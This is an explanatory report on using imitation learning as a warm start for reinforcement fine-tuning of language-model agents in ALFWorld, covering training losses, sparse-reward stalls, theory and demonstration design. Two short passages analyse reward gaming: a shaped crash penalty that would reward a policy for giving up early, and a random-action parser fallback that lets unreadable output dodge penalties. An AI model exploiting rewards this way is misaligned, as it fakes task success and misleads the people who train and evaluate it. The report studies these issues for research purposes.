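# Imitation learning as a warm start for reinforcement fine-tuning of language-model policies in embodied tasks

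## What are the two training stages, and what kind of agent are they applied to?

Imitation followed by trial and error is a common way to train a language model as an agent that carries out tasks in a simulated home or on a robot. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the imitation stage, called behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions from an expert (a person, a scripted planner or a stronger model) completing a task. In the trial-and-error stage, called reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Cloning gives reinforcement fine-tuning a warm start, meaning that the model can already complete some tasks and so has successes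 to learn from.

An embodied task is one that an agent completes by acting step by step in a physical or simulated space, such as finding an egg, heating it and putting it on a table. Some embodied agents output motor commands for a robot arm. Much of the research uses higher-level actions, in simulators where the agent reads a sentence about the room and answers with a short command. Simulating text takes little compute, and a language model can process it without added components.

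### ALFWorld

Many of these experiments use the same text simulator, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which rebuilds scenes from ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in a 3D simulator, as text games. A command such as `go to fridge 1` stands for a series of small movements in the 3D version. The other commands are take, put, open, close, heat, cool, clean and a few more. Training ran at 6.1 episodes per second in text, compared with 0.9 in the 3D rooms.

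The chores come in six types.

| Task type | What the agent must do | Training tasks | Seen test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it somewhere | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object by a lit lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object, then put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Microwave an object, then put it somewhere | 459 | 16 | 23 |
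| Cool & Place | Chill an object, then put it somewhere | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of one kind somewhere | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The seen test set reuses rooms and chores from training but changes the number and location of the objects. The unseen set uses only rooms the agent has never been in, so it is a better test of whether the agent can do chores in general or only in the rooms it trained in. Templates generate the goals, such as "put a hot apple in fridge". A harder set of goals, which people wrote in their own words, includes 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack.

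An episode usually ends after 50 steps if the agent has not finished by then. The standard reward is sparse, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and no partial credit. Some teams adjust this. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), for instance, gives partial credit for steps such as picking up the right object, and found this necessary for small models.

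Demonstrations are easy to get because Shridhar and colleagues also wrote a rule-based expert. It splits a chore into subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and completes them in order. *Masked Diffusion Language Models* replayed the simulator's built-in expert and kept only the successful runs, which left about 1,000 demonstrations averaging 17 actions each.

*Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure* (Kruengkrai and Yoshino, 2025) includes a short example episode in which the agent must put a book on the sofa. The opening observation lists an armchair, a coffee table, a garbage can, a side table, a sofa and a TV stand, each with a number. The agent goes to the sofa and finds a laptop and a pillow. It then goes to the side table, finds three books, a box and a remote control, and takes book 3. Next it issues `close sidetable 1`,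 and the simulator returns "Nothing happens" because a side table can't be closed. The agent goes back to the sofa, puts the book down and receives a reward of 1. Each of its five earlier actions earned 0, including both the useful step of taking the book and the failed attempt to close the table.

An action is admissible if the environment will carry it out in the current state, and `close sidetable 1` was not admissible. Some inadmissible actions come from confusion about what can be done with an object. Others occur because rooms reuse the same numbered labels, so a model may try to go to sofa 2 in a room that has only sofa 1.

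### From a history to a command

The model serves as a policy, a rule that turns the instruction and everything observed so far into the next action. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $u$ is the instruction, the $a$'s are past actions, the $o$'s are the observations that came back, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The history matters because the agent sees only the spot where it is standing. Once it has walked back to the sofa, nothing in the latest observation mentions the two books still on the side table.

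Long histories do not always fit into the model's input. Kruengkrai and Yoshino drop the oldest steps but always keep the opening observation, which contains the goal. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the input contains only the task, the model's two most recent steps and the current observation.

The policy outputs a string of tokens, which a program has to turn into a command. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (Micheli and Fleuret, 2021), the model wrote just the command, followed by a special end token, and its wording was unrestricted. Zhang and colleagues use a prompt that lists the admissible actions at every step and asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags and the chosen command inside another. The program extracts the text between the command tags and passes it to the simulator.

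So an output can fail even if the agent's strategy is good. If the tags are missing, the program finds no command. Format validity is the share of outputs in which it finds one. If the tags are present, the command between them may still be inadmissible. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 0.5 for a response without tags, gives 0.1 for an admissible command that differs from the expert's, and gives 1 for the expert's own command.

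### The behavioural cloning loss

Cloning raises the probability of the expert's actions, token by token. Song and colleagues join the instruction, actions and observations of a demonstration into one long token sequence $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_l$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_k \mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)\,\log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens that belong to actions. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, so it masks the instruction and the observations. The model still reads them as context, but training never asks it to predict what the simulator will say. In Song and colleagues' data the expert's actions include a line of reasoning before each command, and the model learns to copy that as well.

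A small calculation with invented numbers makes the loss concrete. Take the moment in the episode above when the agent is holding the book and the right action is `go to sofa 1`. Suppose that this is four tokens long, and that the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss for the action is

$$-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.2 + \ln 0.8) = 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.63$$

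which is the same as $-\ln 0.072$, since the model would produce the whole command with probability 0.072. More than half of the loss sits on "sofa", the token that carries the decision. If training lifts that one token from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.24 and the probability of the command rises to 0.288. The loss for a demonstration adds up these sums over all of its actions. Authors differ on whether to average afterwards over actions or over demonstrations, which changes the scale and the weight of long demonstrations but little else.

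A known weakness of cloning is that the model trains only on situations the expert reached, but at test time it must handle situations its own actions led to. For example, a scripted expert has little reason to try closing a side table, so its recordings contain little about what to do after the environment replies "Nothing happens." In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) make this mismatch their main argument for training a model on its own attempts.

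### Three kinds of reinforcement fine-tuning

Filtered self-imitation requires the fewest new components. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, a filter discards the failed attempts (rollouts), and the policy trains on the rest as if they were demonstrations. Micheli and Fleuret, who introduced the two-stage method to ALFWorld, call this iterated action modelling and repeat the loop several times. Song and colleagues use a version called rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a baseline, which combines the successful attempts with the original demonstrations.

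It may look odd to call this reinforcement learning, since no reward appears in the loss. Kruengkrai and Yoshino give the reason in a few lines. Let the return $g_t$ be the sum of all rewards that follow from action $a_t$ onwards, and let training maximise the log-probability of each action weighted by its return:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

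With a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 at every other step, $g_t = 0 + 0 + \cdots + 1 = 1$ for every action in a successful rollout. In a failed rollout $g_t$ is always 0, so the rollout drops out of the sum. The remaining terms are the cloning loss with its sign flipped. Maximising $J$ is therefore the same as minimising the cloning loss on the policy's own successes, and the two stages differ only in where the data come from.

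The derivation also shows that every action in a successful rollout gets the same weight, even a mistake like `close sidetable 1`, so training on the book episode makes that mistake more likely. Kruengkrai and Yoshino address this by setting the weight to zero for any action that the simulator answered with a failure message, while keeping the failed action in the history that the model reads.

Preference training makes use of the failures. Song and colleagues let the cloned model attempt each training task once. Where it does worse than the expert, they pair its rollout $e_l$ with the expert's demonstration $e_w$ of the same task, and they drop the pair if both succeed. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

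$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model favours the success over the failure more strongly than the frozen copy does. This form of preference training uses demonstrations twice, first for cloning and then as the winning half of each pair.

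Policy-gradient methods learn from both good and bad rollouts. They give each action an advantage $A$, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, then raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the rest. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the expected outcome comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward. PPO also keeps each update small. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A$, which removes any gain from moving $\rho$ far from 1 in a single update.

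Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives a reward of 10 for success instead of 1, but the division cancels this difference, although the same set-up's penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action does alter the comparison. If all eight rollouts fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero. Feng and colleagues' objective also includes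 a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a type of penalty known as an anchor.

Plain GRPO has the same credit-assignment problem as filtered self-imitation. Zhang and colleagues show a rollout in which the agent successfully puts two rolls of toilet paper in a drawer in 12 steps, which include taking the first roll back out, putting it in again and making a useless trip to the sink. GRPO gives all 12 actions the same advantage. Feng and colleagues' method adds a comparison between actions that different rollouts took in the same state, and Zhang and colleagues refine that by comparing only actions taken at the same stage of the task.

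### Three routes, and a confusing name

These pieces allow three ways of training an agent. Imitation only stops after behavioural cloning. Exploration only, or no-demonstration training, applies reinforcement fine-tuning directly to a pretrained model, as Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do with the Qwen2.5 chat models. Pretraining already gives such a model some useful knowledge, for example that books are likely to be on tables and eggs in fridges. Imitation then exploration, the warm start, uses behavioural cloning followed by reinforcement fine-tuning. Qiao and colleagues use a similar method, in which a stronger teacher model corrects the student on the student's own rollouts before reinforcement fine-tuning.

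Papers use the phrase "cold start" inconsistently. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), a study of simulated navigation, "SFT cold start" refers to the demonstration stage, which teaches the input and output formats and basic navigation. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful meme classification, uses the term for the opposite case, GRPO without any supervised stage. Qiao and colleagues use "cold-start challenge" for the problem of a policy that fails so often that its rewards carry no information. This report therefore uses the clearer term "warm start" in its ordinary sense, as in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), where supervised fine-tuning moves the policy to a region of higher reward before reinforcement learning starts.

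## Why does trial and error stall when the policy starts with no demonstrations?

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs some successes to learn from, and a pretrained model that has seen no demonstrations may not produce any. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm, and before cloning it completed 0 of 100 test tasks. The untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0% on ALFWorld in Song and colleagues' tests.

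### The odds of a first success

Suppose a task takes $H$ steps, and at each step the policy has probability $q$ of producing an output that is both valid and useful. If every step has to go right, the probability of success is

$$p \approx q^H$$

On a ten-step task, a policy with per-step reliability $q = 0.3$ succeeds about 6 times in a million attempts, while one with $q = 0.8$ succeeds about 11% of the time. A less than threefold increase in per-step reliability therefore raises the success rate about 18,000-fold. Longer tasks lower the success rate further. At $q = 0.8$, a policy succeeds only 2.3% of the time over 17 actions, the average length of an ALFWorld demonstration.

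The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the policy can't recover from a mistake, and both assumptions strongly affect the result. If wrong steps only used up time, a policy with $q = 0.3$ would need ten useful steps anywhere among the 50 that ALFWorld allows, and it would succeed about 96% of the time. Its success rate on real household tasks would fall somewhere between 6 in a million and 96%, because walking to the wrong shelf wastes one step, while putting the egg back in the fridge undoes earlier work. A model that doesn't know the command format will get all 50 steps wrong.

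Mistakes also cluster in that last case, so the steps are not independent. Suppose $q$ is 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the overall success rate is 0.3%, which is 512 times what the formula gives for $q = 0.3$. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict a particular model's score. It is more useful for showing why a modest gain in reliability per step, of the kind that cloning provides, can make an otherwise unworkable starting point workable.

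### What a batch of failures teaches

If a batch contains no successes, filtered self-imitation has no data to train on. At a success rate of 6 in a million, one pass through ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks would yield 0.02 successes on average, or one success every 48 passes. At 11%, the same pass would yield about 380. Micheli and Fleuret said they started from a few demonstrations because the reinforcement stage had to begin with a success rate above zero. That is hard in ALFWorld because any string of words counts as an action. They also tried CALM, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on transcripts of many text games, but it could not produce valid ALFWorld actions.

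Preference training and PPO run into the same problem. Under a sparse reward, two failed attempts get the same score, so preference training has no better attempt to learn from unless an expert demonstration serves as the better one. In PPO, a critic trained only on zero rewards learns to predict zero, and the advantage of every action shrinks towards zero as well.

GRPO learns from the outcome only if a group contains both a success and a failure. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, use the term "all-fail group" for a group with no success. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group is informative is

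$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this for groups of eight.

| Success rate $p$ | Chance that a group of 8 is informative |
|---|---|
| 0.0006% (ten steps at $q = 0.3$) | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 8.4% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

The chance of getting an informative group also falls at high success rates, because a group with eight successes is as uninformative as one with eight failures. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define medium-difficulty problems as those with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups are informative.

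The 8.4% row is the training success rate of Dai and colleagues' policy just after cloning. Their training loop discards any group whose eight rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and it keeps sampling until it has 32 informative groups or has tried 160. At a success rate of 8.4%, the formula implies about 64 tries. Below about 2.8%, the loop would typically reach the 160-group limit before finding 32 informative groups. At 0.1%, all 160 groups (1,280 rollouts) would yield only one or two informative ones, and at zero the loop would find none however long it ran.

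An average success rate can overstate how often trial and error gives a policy something to learn from. Hou and colleagues trained an agent to fix software bugs, which is not an embodied task but has the same sparse reward and long episodes. They sorted its 3,200 training tasks by difficulty. The starting policy, which had already learned the format for using its tools, solved 99.4% of 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of 1,771 hard ones. The average is about 11%, and if every task had that success rate, 60% of groups of eight attempts would be informative. Applying the formula to each difficulty level separately gives less than 3%, because the policy nearly always succeeds on the easy tasks and nearly always fails on the rest.

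GRPO still raised the success rate to 10.9% on the medium tasks and 6.4% on the hard tasks. A low starting rate therefore slows learning a great deal, but learning stops only if the rate is exactly zero.

Rare successes have a large effect on training partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. One success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 when there are two. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a study of hard reasoning problems, drops this division because it makes training less stable, and calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of such problems performed worse (correlation −0.86). That fits the account above, but a weaker model fails more problems for any reason, so the correlation can't show which causes which.

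### What the theory says

The theory predates language models, and it describes the problem in terms of which states a policy visits.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a chain of states and a goal at the far end. Two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal and one moves it closer. An agent that picks actions at random takes $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average to reach the goal, where $n$ is the length of the chain. For $n = 50$ this is more than $10^{15}$ steps. Until the agent reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This is close to the gradient's true size, which is tiny, but it doesn't provide the direction that training needs.

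They then bound how far a policy can be from the best one after training appears to have finished. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time in training that it spends in state $s$. Suppose that no other policy offers an average advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ over the states that $\pi$ currently visits. Then the best policy $\pi^*$ beats it by at most

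$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The ratio on the right is the distribution mismatch. It is large if there is a state that the best policy visits often and the current policy hardly ever visits.

For example, suppose the best policy spends 5% of its time standing at a microwave with an egg in hand, and the current policy spends 0.0005% of its time there. The ratio is at least 10,000. The current policy may get almost no reward and still look impossible to improve when gains are averaged over the states it visits.

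The result assumes that the algorithm can start rollouts from a chosen distribution of states, which Kakade and Langford call a restart distribution, and that it has a subroutine for finding a nearly optimal improvement over the states the policy visits. They suggest choosing the restart distribution using prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go, and demonstrations contain that kind of knowledge.

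Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a similar bound for ordinary policy-gradient training. The gap to the best policy is at most the mismatch ratio multiplied by the largest gain indicated by the gradient. A small gradient is therefore evidence of a good policy only if that policy already visits the right states. Cloning shrinks the ratio by training the policy to reach the microwave from its usual starting point, while restarts shrink it by placing the agent at the microwave directly. A looser version of the bound replaces $d_\pi$ with the distribution of starting states, so cloning does not change its ratio, which can be infinite if every rollout starts in the same place.

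Agarwal and colleagues also show that the gradient can be tiny even when it is computed exactly, so unlucky sampling is not the whole problem. In a chain of length $H$ where the policy picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the exact gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, and the mismatch ratio grows at least as fast as $4^H$, up to a constant. As stated, the gradient bound applies only to chains of several hundred states or more, so it doesn't cover a 17-step chore.

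Several assumptions limit how far this theorem applies to language models. It uses a separate parameter for each combination of state and action, whereas a language model shares parameters, so learning to open a fridge in one kitchen helps in the next. It also covers only methods that follow the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to explore systematically can solve the same chain in a polynomial number of samples. They also prove that natural policy gradient, a variant of these gradient methods, converges at a rate that does not depend on the mismatch ratio. But this requires the exact advantage of every action in every state, which an agent that has never succeeded cannot estimate.

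### Jump-Start RL

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) compares learning with and without help from an existing policy. Its hard case is a combination lock with $H$ steps and two actions at each step. One action is right, and the other sends the agent to a permanent dead end. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the whole sequence. An agent choosing at random succeeds with probability $1/2^H$ (the $q^H$ formula with $q = 0.5$), so it needs $2^H$ attempts on average to see a reward. This lower bound applies to methods that choose uniformly at random until they have seen a reward. The lock is a worst case by construction, since it allows no recovery.

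Jump-Start RL adds a guide policy, which can come from cloning, earlier reinforcement learning or a hand-written script. The guide takes the first $h$ steps of each rollout and the learner takes the rest. At first, $h$ is nearly the whole task, so the learner has to discover only the last step. Once the learner does well enough, $h$ shrinks and the learner takes over earlier. With a perfect guide on a ten-step lock, each stage takes about two tries, or about 20 in total, instead of 1,024 without the guide.

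The formal result covers imperfect guides. After $T$ rollouts, the learner's shortfall is at most of order

$$C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A\,/\,T^{1/2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $C$ measures how well the guide covers the right states. Solving for $T$ shows that the number of rollouts needed grows with $H^5$, if the other quantities stay fixed. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by 32. In the lock without a guide, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies it by 1,024. The advantage appears only on longer tasks, since $10^5$ is already far more than $2^{10}$.

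The key coverage assumption is that the guide visits every state the best policy visits, at most $C$ times less often, though it can choose bad actions there. This weak requirement suggests that even mediocre demonstrations could be useful if they pass through the right states. The proof also assumes that the learner improves one step at a time, working backwards from the end. A warm-started language model usually updates all its steps at once, so the guarantee doesn't transfer to it directly.

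Uchendu and colleagues tested the full method on simulated robot grasping with a vision-based policy. With 20 demonstrations, cloning alone picked up an object 19% of the time. A standard reinforcement learning method with the same demonstrations in its memory scored 0%, and adding the guide raised its success rate to 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all three scored between 92% and 95%, which suggests that reaching the right states was no longer the difficulty.

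### Other ways past the same obstacle

Demonstrations are one way to get a learner its first successes, and each alternative has its own costs.

Dense or shaped rewards give partial credit for intermediate progress, so failed rollouts can receive different rewards. Someone has to define progress for each type of task, and the simulator has to detect it. Shaping can also encourage the wrong behavior. Dai and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each program that crashes. On its own, this would reward a policy for giving up early to avoid errors, so they also subtract 0.2 for failures that end within 50 simulator steps.

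GRPO's scaling magnifies the effect of small shaped rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, seven with one crash each and one with none, the rewards differ by only 0.05. But after division by the standard deviation, the crash-free failure gets the same advantage as a lone success among seven failures, so training would strongly reinforce failing without a crash. Dai and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups in which every rollout fails, even though the crash penalties make the rewards unequal.

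A curriculum can start the learner near the goal and move the starting point back as it improves. Restarting from arbitrary states is easy in many simulators but usually impossible on a physical robot. Jump-Start RL avoids such restarts by having a guide policy bring the learner to the starting point in each episode, but this requires running a second policy and tuning when to shorten its part. A bad guide can make learning slower than random exploration, and Uchendu and colleagues give the example of one trained to stand still in a maze. *Max Out GRPO Signal* applies the same idea to reasoning problems by giving the model the opening part of a reference solution and adjusting its length until the success rate reaches a target. This still requires a demonstration for each problem, in the form of the reference solution.

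Zhang and colleagues' prompt lists the admissible actions. This helps because $q$ is the chance that a command is valid times the chance that a valid command is useful. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, then $q$ is 0.3. A list that makes every command valid raises $q$ to 0.6, and success on a ten-step task rises from 6 in a million to 0.6%. About 5% of groups of eight would then be informative, which is slow but workable. However, the simulator has to compute the list at every step, the prompt gets longer, and the task is easier than one where the agent must work out the commands itself. The method also doesn't apply to a robot arm with continuous movements, because its possible actions can't be listed.

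**Help from a stronger model on failed tasks.** Hou and colleagues ask a stronger model for help only when every rollout in a group fails. The stronger model picks a point in one of the failed rollouts and writes three short continuations from there. The learner then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation, and it trains on the continuations that led to a success. After training, the agent solved 18.9% of the software tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% with GRPO alone and 15.9% when the stronger model wrote complete solutions. The complete solutions took about 113,000 turns from the stronger model, compared with 94,000 for the continuations. The method needs an environment that can resume from the middle of an episode, up to nine extra rollouts for each failed group, and a stronger model that can do the task. Dai and colleagues' stronger model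 took 1,620 attempts to produce 100 successful demonstrations.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several fixes for groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. DAPO resamples until the rewards in a group differ, and GRESO predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them. Both save computation, but neither makes a success more likely on a problem the model can't solve. RL-ZVP calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, which gives a non-zero update that carries no information about whether the task was done. Older exploration methods favour actions whose value is still uncertain, and they have polynomial guarantees without a guide policy. But Uchendu and colleagues note that these methods depend on measuring that uncertainty, which is difficult for large neural networks.

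## What do the demonstrations teach: the output format, the valid actions or the task itself?

The gain in reliability from cloning could have several causes. The model may only have learned where to put its command so that a program can find it, in which case a better prompt or parser could replace the demonstrations. Or it may have learned which commands are valid in a kitchen, or how to heat an egg. A single success rate does not separate these effects.

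### Five lessons and how to measure them

| Lesson | Example of a failure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The reply contains no command that the program can find | Format validity |
| Grammar and admissible actions | `go to sofa 2` in a room with one sofa | Share of extracted commands that the environment rejects |
| Completion | The agent puts one of two books on the sofa and never fetches the other | Success on two-part tasks compared with one-part tasks; errors in signalling "done" |
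| Strategy | The agent searches every drawer for an egg before trying the fridge | Success and number of steps when the commands are valid; loops |
| Reasoning style | The reasoning ignores the objects in view | How often the reasoning names an observed object; success without the reasoning |

In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), the agent issues a readable command, `go to cabinet 1`, twice in a row, and the second one fails because the agent is already there. The ALFWorld prompts in *Cortex* (2026) use the message "Nothing happened" for invalid actions like this one and "No action found" for replies without a command. Kruengkrai and Yoshino classify the causes of rejected commands.

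Completion is harder to observe in ALFWorld because the simulator ends the episode as soon as the goal is met, so the agent never has to decide that it has finished. Two-part tasks still give a rough measure. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model with the admissible actions in its prompt. It solved 30.5% of Pick & Place tasks and 0.15% of Pick Two & Place tasks, which use the same commands. If placing the second object were an independent repeat of placing the first, the model should have solved about 9%. Episodes ended after 30 steps, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

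ALFWorld requires only a simple strategy. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits places in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object tends to be in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. Once it has the object, it follows a template such as take, clean, place. The script solved all 134 unseen games in 9.7 steps on average, while the simulator's built-in expert solved 90.3%. A few thousand demonstrations contain all the information this script requires.

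Chen and Chen also measure whether an agent reacts to what it reads. They edit the input so that the right next action changes, and compute

$$R = \sigma\,\big[\pi(A \mid x') - \pi(A \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the edited one and $A$ is the set of actions that the edit affects. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ if the edit should make those actions more likely and $-1$ if it should make them less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. They replaced the feedback from a successful action with "Nothing happens", and a 7B agent trained with Feng and colleagues' method scored 0.03. When actions silently failed, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. That agent had learned without demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how cloned agents behave.

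Reasoning style is the vaguest of the five. Che and colleagues counted how often the reasoning named an object that the agent had observed. When the prompt did not list actions, the rate was 7.5% for the untrained model and 28% to 43% after several kinds of training. Reinforcement learning can also damage this habit. *GTR* (2025) addresses "thought collapse", in which an agent's written reasoning stops responding to its input.

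### A parser that guesses

In 2024, a widely cited experiment dealt with unreadable output by replacing it with a random move. Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, trained LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that reads images as well as text. The tasks were four number and card games and a version of ALFWorld with pictures. The prompt described the task, listed the legal actions and asked for a reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The reasoning went under "thoughts" and the command under "action". A parser then turned the reply $v$ into a move:

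$$f(v) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } v \text{ contains an "action" field with the value } a \\ \text{a random legal action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line makes every reply move the episode along, even if the model never writes valid JSON. The agent therefore reaches new states and may receive a reward by chance, so training can continue before the model has learned the format. Without that line, such a model would stay in its starting state until time ran out.

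However, when the random move is good, the fallback makes unreadable text more likely, because PPO pairs the text that the model wrote with the reward for that move. On average, unreadable text gets the same reward as a random legal move, so training favors valid JSON only if the model's own choices are better than random ones. In ALFWorld, the reward was 50 for finishing, 1 for each subgoal and −1 for an inadmissible command. If the fallback applies only when the parser finds no action, as in the formula, then broken JSON avoids the penalty that a well-formed but impossible command incurs.

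The fallback to a random action also works much better when there are few actions. An ALFWorld prompt that Zhai and colleagues print lists 49 admissible commands, so a random choice has about a 2% chance of being any particular one. In NumberLine, their simplest game, the agent has ten moves to bring a number between 0 and 5 to a target by adding or subtracting 1. If the start and target are two different numbers picked at random, a model that never wrote a readable action would still reach the target about 60% of the time through random moves.

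The reasoning raised a separate problem. PPO needs the probability of the action, but the model has written a whole paragraph before it. Zhai and colleagues scale the reasoning down by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \pi(a) = \lambda \log P(\text{thoughts}) + \log P(\text{action} \mid \text{thoughts})$$

In ALFWorld the reasoning had an average log-probability of −20.3 and the action −0.4, so the reasoning would make up 98% of the total without scaling. Scaling also affects PPO's clipping. If an update raises the log-probability of the reasoning by 1, the ratio $\rho$ grows by a factor of 2.7 without scaling and 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used for ALFWorld. On NumberLine, training failed when $\lambda$ was 0.7 or more and when it was 0.1 or less.

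All five tasks got supervised data first, so this experiment never tested whether the fallback could stand in for a warm start.

| Task | Supervised examples | Source | Success after cloning | Best success during reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 20,000 | Solver program | 24.8% | 89.4% |
| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | 50,000 | Solver program | 23.0% | 50.0% |
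| Points24 (make 24 from four cards) | 50,000 | Solver program | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Blackjack | 50,000 | Solver program | 23.1% | 40.2% |
| ALFWorld | About 45,000 | GPT-4V | 17.7% | 21.7% |

On NumberLine, the model scored far below the 60% that random moves would give, even after 20,000 correct examples. If the test used the same parser, most of its replies must have contained a readable action, since unreadable ones would have pulled the score up towards 60%. That would mean the model had learned to write the JSON but was choosing bad moves. It may have misread the images, since Zhai and colleagues found that misread cards were among the main causes of failure in Points24.

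No solver was available to write the reasoning for ALFWorld, so the demonstrations were 1,000 recorded episodes played by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. GPT-4V completed only 19.4% of them, so most of the demonstrations were failures. The cloned model's success rate, 17.7%, is close to GPT-4V's. This is about as close as the literature comes to a warm start that teaches the format without the task. Reinforcement fine-tuning then added only four percentage points, measured at the best point in training.

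Removing the "thoughts" field from both stages lowered success after reinforcement fine-tuning from 89.4% to 26.9% on NumberLine and from 21.7% to 16.3% on ALFWorld.

### Three roles with three formats

An agent has more to learn from cloning when its output has more structure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-HRL, a system in which one model plays three roles. A planner writes the next subtask. An executor writes a command and a True/False flag for whether the subtask is complete. A note-taker updates a short summary of progress after each step, so that the other two don't need the full history.

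Zhen and colleagues say they cloned first partly because of the three output structures. They took expert runs from the benchmarks and used simple rules and the language model DeepSeek to divide them into subtasks and write the progress notes. They then trained their own model on separate sets of examples for the three roles. When the subtask is to find something, the note ends with a list of the places already checked, so a model that copies the format also learns to keep track of its search.

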